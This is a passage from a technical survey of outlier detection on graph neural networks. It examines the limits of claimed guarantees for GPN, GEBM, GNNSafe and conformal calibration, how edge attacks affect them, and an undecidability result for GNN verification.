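5. On the synthetic graph, separate the outliers whose correct status survives the change from those whose status doesn't.

The most important comparison is with the detector that uses only features. If it catches 40% of outliers, that 40% is certified against any number of edge changes, because the detector ignores edges. The smoothed detector is worth the extra computation only if it certifies more than 40% against a realistic attack, such as three added edges. If it certifies less, a developer who needs a guarantee against edge attacks would do better with the features-only detector.

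## Other kinds of guarantee, and the limits of proof on graphs

Some papers call a graph detector "provable" or "rigorous" based on a theorem that involves no attacker. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know which inputs the theorem covers, whether it limits missed outliers or false alarms, and whether it allows for an attacker changing the graph.

### Extreme features

GPN, the detector from Stadler and colleagues that averages evidence over a graph, comes with a theorem about extreme features. Take a node without neighbours and multiply its feature vector x by a growing factor δ. For almost every x, the evidence for each class c disappears:

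$$\beta_c(\delta x)\to 0\quad\text{as }\delta\to\infty$$

The proof assumes that the encoder is a ReLU network and that the affine function it computes on each region has independent rows. The encoder's output then grows without limit as the input moves outward along a ray, and the estimated density of training data around that output falls to zero. Only the prior count remains, so the detection score falls to its minimum.

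The theorem rules out the overconfidence that ordinary networks show far from the data, but only for isolated nodes. The table shows AUROCs on Cora-ML. For the first two rows, Stadler and colleagues replaced the features of selected nodes with noise and compared each node's score before and after.

| Outliers | Energy score of a GNN | GPN, features only | GPN, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features drawn from a normal distribution | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.565 |
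| Features set to 0 or 1 at random | 0.663 | 0.895 | 0.552 |
| Classes left out of training | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.863 |

Gaussian noise is extreme here because real Cora-ML features only record which words a paper contains. GPN detects the noise perfectly from the features, as the theorem suggests, but can barely detect it after mixing in the neighbours' evidence. For classes left out of training, the neighbours' evidence improves detection, so a developer can't simply ignore it.

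The theorem also gives no value of δ at which the score must be below the threshold. An attacker who changes a few words in a profile stays near δ = 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that GPN has no guaranteed behaviour for outliers close to the training data.

### An energy that can't grow forever

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann prove a similar result for their detector, GEBM, in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*. They interpret the exponential of the detection score as an unnormalised density over possible features, which requires its total over all possible inputs to be finite. With an ordinary energy score the total is almost never finite, because the logits keep growing in some directions. Under a simple assumption about the directions of the network's weights, the probability of a finite total is at most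 (1/2)^(CL), where C is the number of classes and L is the number of unbounded regions on which the network is affine. With seven classes and one such region, this bound is 1/128.

GEBM therefore adds a penalty for unusual logits. It fits a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² to each class's logit in the training data. Apart from a constant, a logit f then contributes

$$f-\gamma\,\frac{(f-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

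where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of f, so it eventually outweighs f itself. With μ = 10, σ² = 4 and γ = 1, a logit of 100 contributes −912.5.

Near the data, an attacker can still change the score substantially under the same formula. A logit of 7 contributes 5.9, one of 10 contributes 10, and one of 14 contributes 12, the maximum. If the threshold is 8, raising an outlier's logit from 7 to 10 is enough to hide it, even when the density is well behaved at infinity.

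The theorem that the total is finite doesn't hold as stated, either. Cora has 1,433 features per node. If the network's first layer has 64 units, there are at least 1,369 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any output. The density is constant along all of them, so its total over an unbounded feature space is infinite. The result about scaling an input by a growing factor still holds, because almost no input lies exactly along one of those directions. But it doesn't cover every way of moving far from the data. Someone can move a node's features any distance from the training data in one of the unused directions without changing its features-only score. GPN's encoder also ignores some directions whenever its first layer has fewer units than the input has features.

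GEBM has another property that matters more against an attacker, though the paper doesn't present it as a certificate. It computes three energies for each node: one from the node's features alone, one that captures conflicts with its neighbours, and one for its wider group. It combines them as

$$E=\log\big(e^{E_{\text{own}}}+e^{E_{\text{local}}}+e^{E_{\text{group}}}\big)$$

The result is never lower than the largest of the three. The detection score is −E, so it can never exceed the node's features-only score. If an outlier's features-only score is 2 and an attacker surrounds it with nodes that raise the other two scores to 9, the combined score is still just under 2. So with fixed weights and a fixed threshold, every outlier whose features-only score is below the threshold stays flagged, regardless of changes to the edges or to other nodes.

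GEBM can certify no more outliers in this way than a features-only detector, which uses just the first energy, catches. Combining the energies lowers every in-distribution score too, so GEBM's threshold for a given false-alarm rate can't be higher than the features-only detector's. The guarantee also doesn't prevent false alarms, because bad neighbours can pull down a normal node's score.

### GNNSafe's margin

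The abstract of the GNNSafe paper says that theory guarantees "an overall distinguishable margin" between in-distribution and outlier scores. The margin appears in the paper's third proposition, which is about GNNSafe++, a version that also trains on example outliers. The two propositions discussed earlier, on the effects of training and propagation, don't establish a margin.

Wu and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the scores of in-distribution training nodes above one limit and those of the example outliers below another, say 7 and 2. Their proposition starts from a model that already meets both limits, and concludes that its class probabilities also minimise the classification loss. The proof therefore shows that the two training goals needn't conflict, but it assumes the margin between the two sets of scores rather than guaranteeing it.

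The argument is that adding a constant to every logit changes the energy score but not the class probabilities, as in the earlier example of (3, 0, 0) and (10, 7, 7). One can then shift the logits of the best possible classifier until the scores satisfy both limits. This shows that suitable logits exist, but it doesn't prove the proposition's claim that every model with the margin classifies well. For example, the logits (7, 10, 7) have the same energy score as (10, 7, 7) but favour a different class. Yang and colleagues attribute some of GNNSafe's errors to this same freedom to shift the logits.

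A margin on the training nodes doesn't guarantee one on new outliers. On a large citation network, Wu and colleagues used papers from before 2015 as in-distribution data, those from 2015 and 2016 as example outliers, and those from after 2017 as test outliers. GNNSafe++ accepted 77.4% of the test outliers at the usual threshold, compared with 87.0% for plain GNNSafe. On a network of Twitch users, GNNSafe++ accepted 33.6%. Neither test included an attack on the detector, and none of the three propositions covers changes to edges or features.

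### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration gives a guarantee about a detector's errors, and it works with any score. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply it to whole graphs in *Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection with adaptive data augmentation*. Their detector, CGOD, scores several altered versions of each graph and combines the results. They claim "rigorous control over the false positive rate". By false positives they mean in-distribution graphs flagged as outliers, whereas FPR95 counts missed outliers.

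Suppose a developer has 99 in-distribution graphs that played no part in training the detector, and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

1. Score the 99 graphs and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.
3. Flag a new graph if its score is below the threshold.

If the new graph is in-distribution, every order of its score and the 99 others is equally likely. This assumption is called *exchangeability*. The new graph then has a 5 in 100 chance of having one of the five lowest scores, and without ties the detector flags it in exactly those cases. The argument doesn't show how good the score is.

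The same rule is often written with a p-value, the new graph's rank divided by 100. Cai and colleagues describe CGOD as flagging p-values *below* 5%, which here covers only the four lowest ranks, a rate of 4%. With fewer than 19 calibration graphs, a detector can't flag anything at the 5% level, because even the lowest rank has a p-value above 0.05.

The 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that the rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution and can exceed this average. With 99 graphs and the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, the long-run rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a stated probability. The developer would have to use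 the second-lowest score to be at least 90% sure of staying at or below 5%, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%.

Even a detector that gives every graph a random score can have this guarantee. It flags 5% of in-distribution graphs, as intended, but misses 95% of outliers. The detectors in Cai and colleagues' synthetic tests did little better. A developer could limit missed outliers by calibrating on labelled outliers instead, but the limit would only hold for outliers from the same source.

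The scoring rule must also be independent of the calibration graphs, so CGOD trains its alterations on one set of in-distribution graphs and calibrates on another. Cai and colleagues warn that detectors that keep adjusting to the graphs they receive need a guarantee that accounts for the adjustments.

### Calibration inside a single graph

Nodes in one graph influence each other's scores, so exchangeability is less obvious for node-level detectors. *HeAD-CP* (2026), which predicts sets of classes, avoids the problem by treating the whole graph and the trained GNN as fixed. The only randomness in its proof is the choice of calibration nodes and test node. The same reasoning works for a detector if the calibration nodes are a random sample of the in-distribution nodes in the graph and the test node comes from the rest.

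An account that joins next month isn't part of that random split. Bojchevski explains in *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* that calibrating on today's graph and testing on a later, larger one gives scores that aren't exchangeable, even if the nodes are, because the new edges change the scores. Recomputing the calibration scores on the current graph each time restores the guarantee if all orders of the nodes are equally likely, but graphs with that property are either dense or empty, unlike most real networks. A weighted threshold covers graphs in which the edges arrive in random order.

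### What an attacker does to the guarantee

An attacker who alters a graph after calibration breaks exchangeability. If they can push an in-distribution graph's score below all 99 calibration scores, the detector will always flag it, and the 5% limit no longer holds for that graph. The limit applies only to wrongly flagging in-distribution graphs, so it never protected against an attacker who wants an outlier accepted.

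Experiments on images confirm the problem. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reports that, under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, ordinary conformal prediction sets contained the true label less often than the nominal rate. *EvA* notes that calibration and test nodes exchange information through the GNN, so in a node-level detector an adversarial change can also move the threshold.

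### Restoring the guarantee within a budget

Robust conformal prediction makes the detector more lenient by as much as an attacker could have moved the score. The method from Zargarbashi and colleagues computes an upper bound on each class's score over all inputs within the attack budget, and includes the class in the predicted set if that bound reaches the clean threshold. The clean input is within the budget of the altered one, so the bound is at least as high as the clean score. Any class in the clean input's predicted set therefore stays in the set after the attack.

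For a detector, the same argument means accepting an input if some input within the budget could have scored above the threshold. False alarms then stay at or below 5% on average, even if an attacker alters every in-distribution input. On graphs, the detector has to consider the reverse of the attacker's possible changes. For example, if the attacker may have added three edges, the detector must consider removing three.

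*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes an earlier method that moves the threshold instead. The method averages the score over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and rescales the average so that changing the input by a distance d can't move it by more than d/s. It then shifts the threshold by d/s. Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced this with the tighter bounds from the previous section, and a developer can combine their protection for test inputs with their protection for calibration data.

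The smoothed detector from the previous section, with a deletion probability of 0.9, illustrates the drawback of this on graphs. Suppose calibration on clean graphs gives a threshold of 0.5. By the earlier argument, adding r edges to an in-distribution graph leaves its average at least 0.9ʳ times what it was, so lowering the threshold to 0.5 × 0.9ʳ keeps the 5% limit. But a lower threshold makes it easier to hide an outlier. The last row below combines the lowered threshold with the earlier bound on how far added edges can raise an outlier's average.

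| Edges the attacker may add | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that keeps false alarms at 5% | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| An outlier provably stays flagged if its clean average is below | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.265 | 0.128 | none |

With four added edges, even an outlier with an average of 0 could reach 0.344 and pass. Robust conformal prediction could therefore bound false alarms for a graph detector, but with this amount of noise it can't be combined with a certificate against missed outliers beyond three added edges. These figures assume exact averages, and sampling errors would make them slightly worse.

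Later methods need far fewer than the 10,000 noisy copies per input that Zargarbashi and colleagues used. According to Bojchevski, the method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* needs about 150, and the one in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one for each calibration and test input, while producing prediction sets about as large as the first method's with 120 copies.

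A developer who doesn't want a more lenient detector can instead calculate how much an attack could degrade the ordinary one. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) bounds this degradation for an unmodified conformal method, for all attack budgets at once. If a detector's score moves by at most d when the input moves by d, an attack of length d can cause false alarms only among in-distribution inputs that score less than d above the threshold or are already below it. The developer can estimate how common these inputs are from held-out data.

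### Questions that no algorithm can settle

All the guarantees so far concern particular detectors or particular inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no program can decide, for every graph-level GNN, whether it ever behaves badly when graphs can be any size. For a detector that turns a GNN's output into "accept" or "flag", behaving badly might mean accepting a graph of a forbidden kind.

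Their proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general. A player has several kinds of tile, each with one word on top and one below, and may use each kind as often as they like. The problem is to decide whether tiles can be lined up so that the top and bottom rows spell the same text. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order 1, 3, 1, 2 works, since both rows read aabbaaabb. Other sets of tiles may have no solution, and there's no general limit on how long a row one would have to try.

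Sälzer and Lange turn each puzzle into a GNN in three steps.

1. They represent a solution as a graph. One chain of nodes spells the top row and another the bottom row, with edges between them marking where tiles begin.
2. They write conditions, each involving a node and its neighbours or a sum over the whole graph, that only a correct solution satisfies.
3. They build a GNN that adds a positive penalty for every violated condition, so that its output is 0 only if the graph is a solution.

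A program that could always decide whether a GNN outputs 0 for some graph would therefore solve every such puzzle, which no program can do. A small change to the construction shows that no program can always decide whether a GNN assigns every permitted graph to the right class.

Trying graphs one size after another doesn't get around this. For a fixed set of nodes and edges, the GNN becomes an ordinary ReLU network, and existing methods can decide whether any features produce the bad output. The search will therefore eventually find a bad graph if one exists, but it will never end if none does, and the user can't tell which case they are in while it is still running.

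Node-level GNNs are different if each node can have only a limited number of neighbours. A GNN with k layers uses nothing more than k edges away from a node, and Sälzer and Lange show that some tree of depth k always gives the same output as that node's real neighbourhood. There are finitely many such trees, so a program can check them all.

Node-level verification is still impractical. With two layers and at most ten neighbours per node, there are 184,756 tree shapes, and each must be verified separately. With three layers there are about 10⁴³. Decidability also depends on which conditions a user can specify. If a condition can require one node to be connected to all the others, the GNN can gather information from the whole graph through that node, and the node-level question becomes undecidable too.

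Both theorems concern linear conditions on the output of GNNs that use ReLU networks and sum the vectors of each node's neighbours. An energy score isn't linear in the logits, so the positive result doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to the largest logit. The energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most log C for C classes, which is 1.95 for Cora's seven. A verifier could therefore prove that no node reaches an energy of 8.3 by showing that no logit reaches 6.35.

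### One finite graph and a fixed budget

None of this rules out the per-input certificates of the last two sections. Liu and colleagues' definition of robustness for their exact verifier, GNNev, fixes the set of nodes, allows only listed edges to change, and sets budgets for changes to edges and features. If the list has 20 edges, there are at most 2²⁰ graphs, or about a million, and each leaves an ordinary network to check. Sälzer and Lange make the same point about earlier work on certificates, where limiting the number of changes to a given graph also limits the size of the graphs considered. The obstacle there is the time needed to check so many combinations of edges, which better bounds and faster computers can reduce.

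The impossibility result rules out only a program that gives a correct answer for every GNN and always finishes. It still allows programs that sometimes answer "unknown", as methods based on bounds do, and proofs about a single design. For example, GEBM's limit on edge attacks holds for graphs of any size because of the way that detector combines its three energies. A paper that claims to verify every graph-level GNN over all graphs must be restricting the graphs, the networks or the questions, and its guarantee holds only under that restriction.
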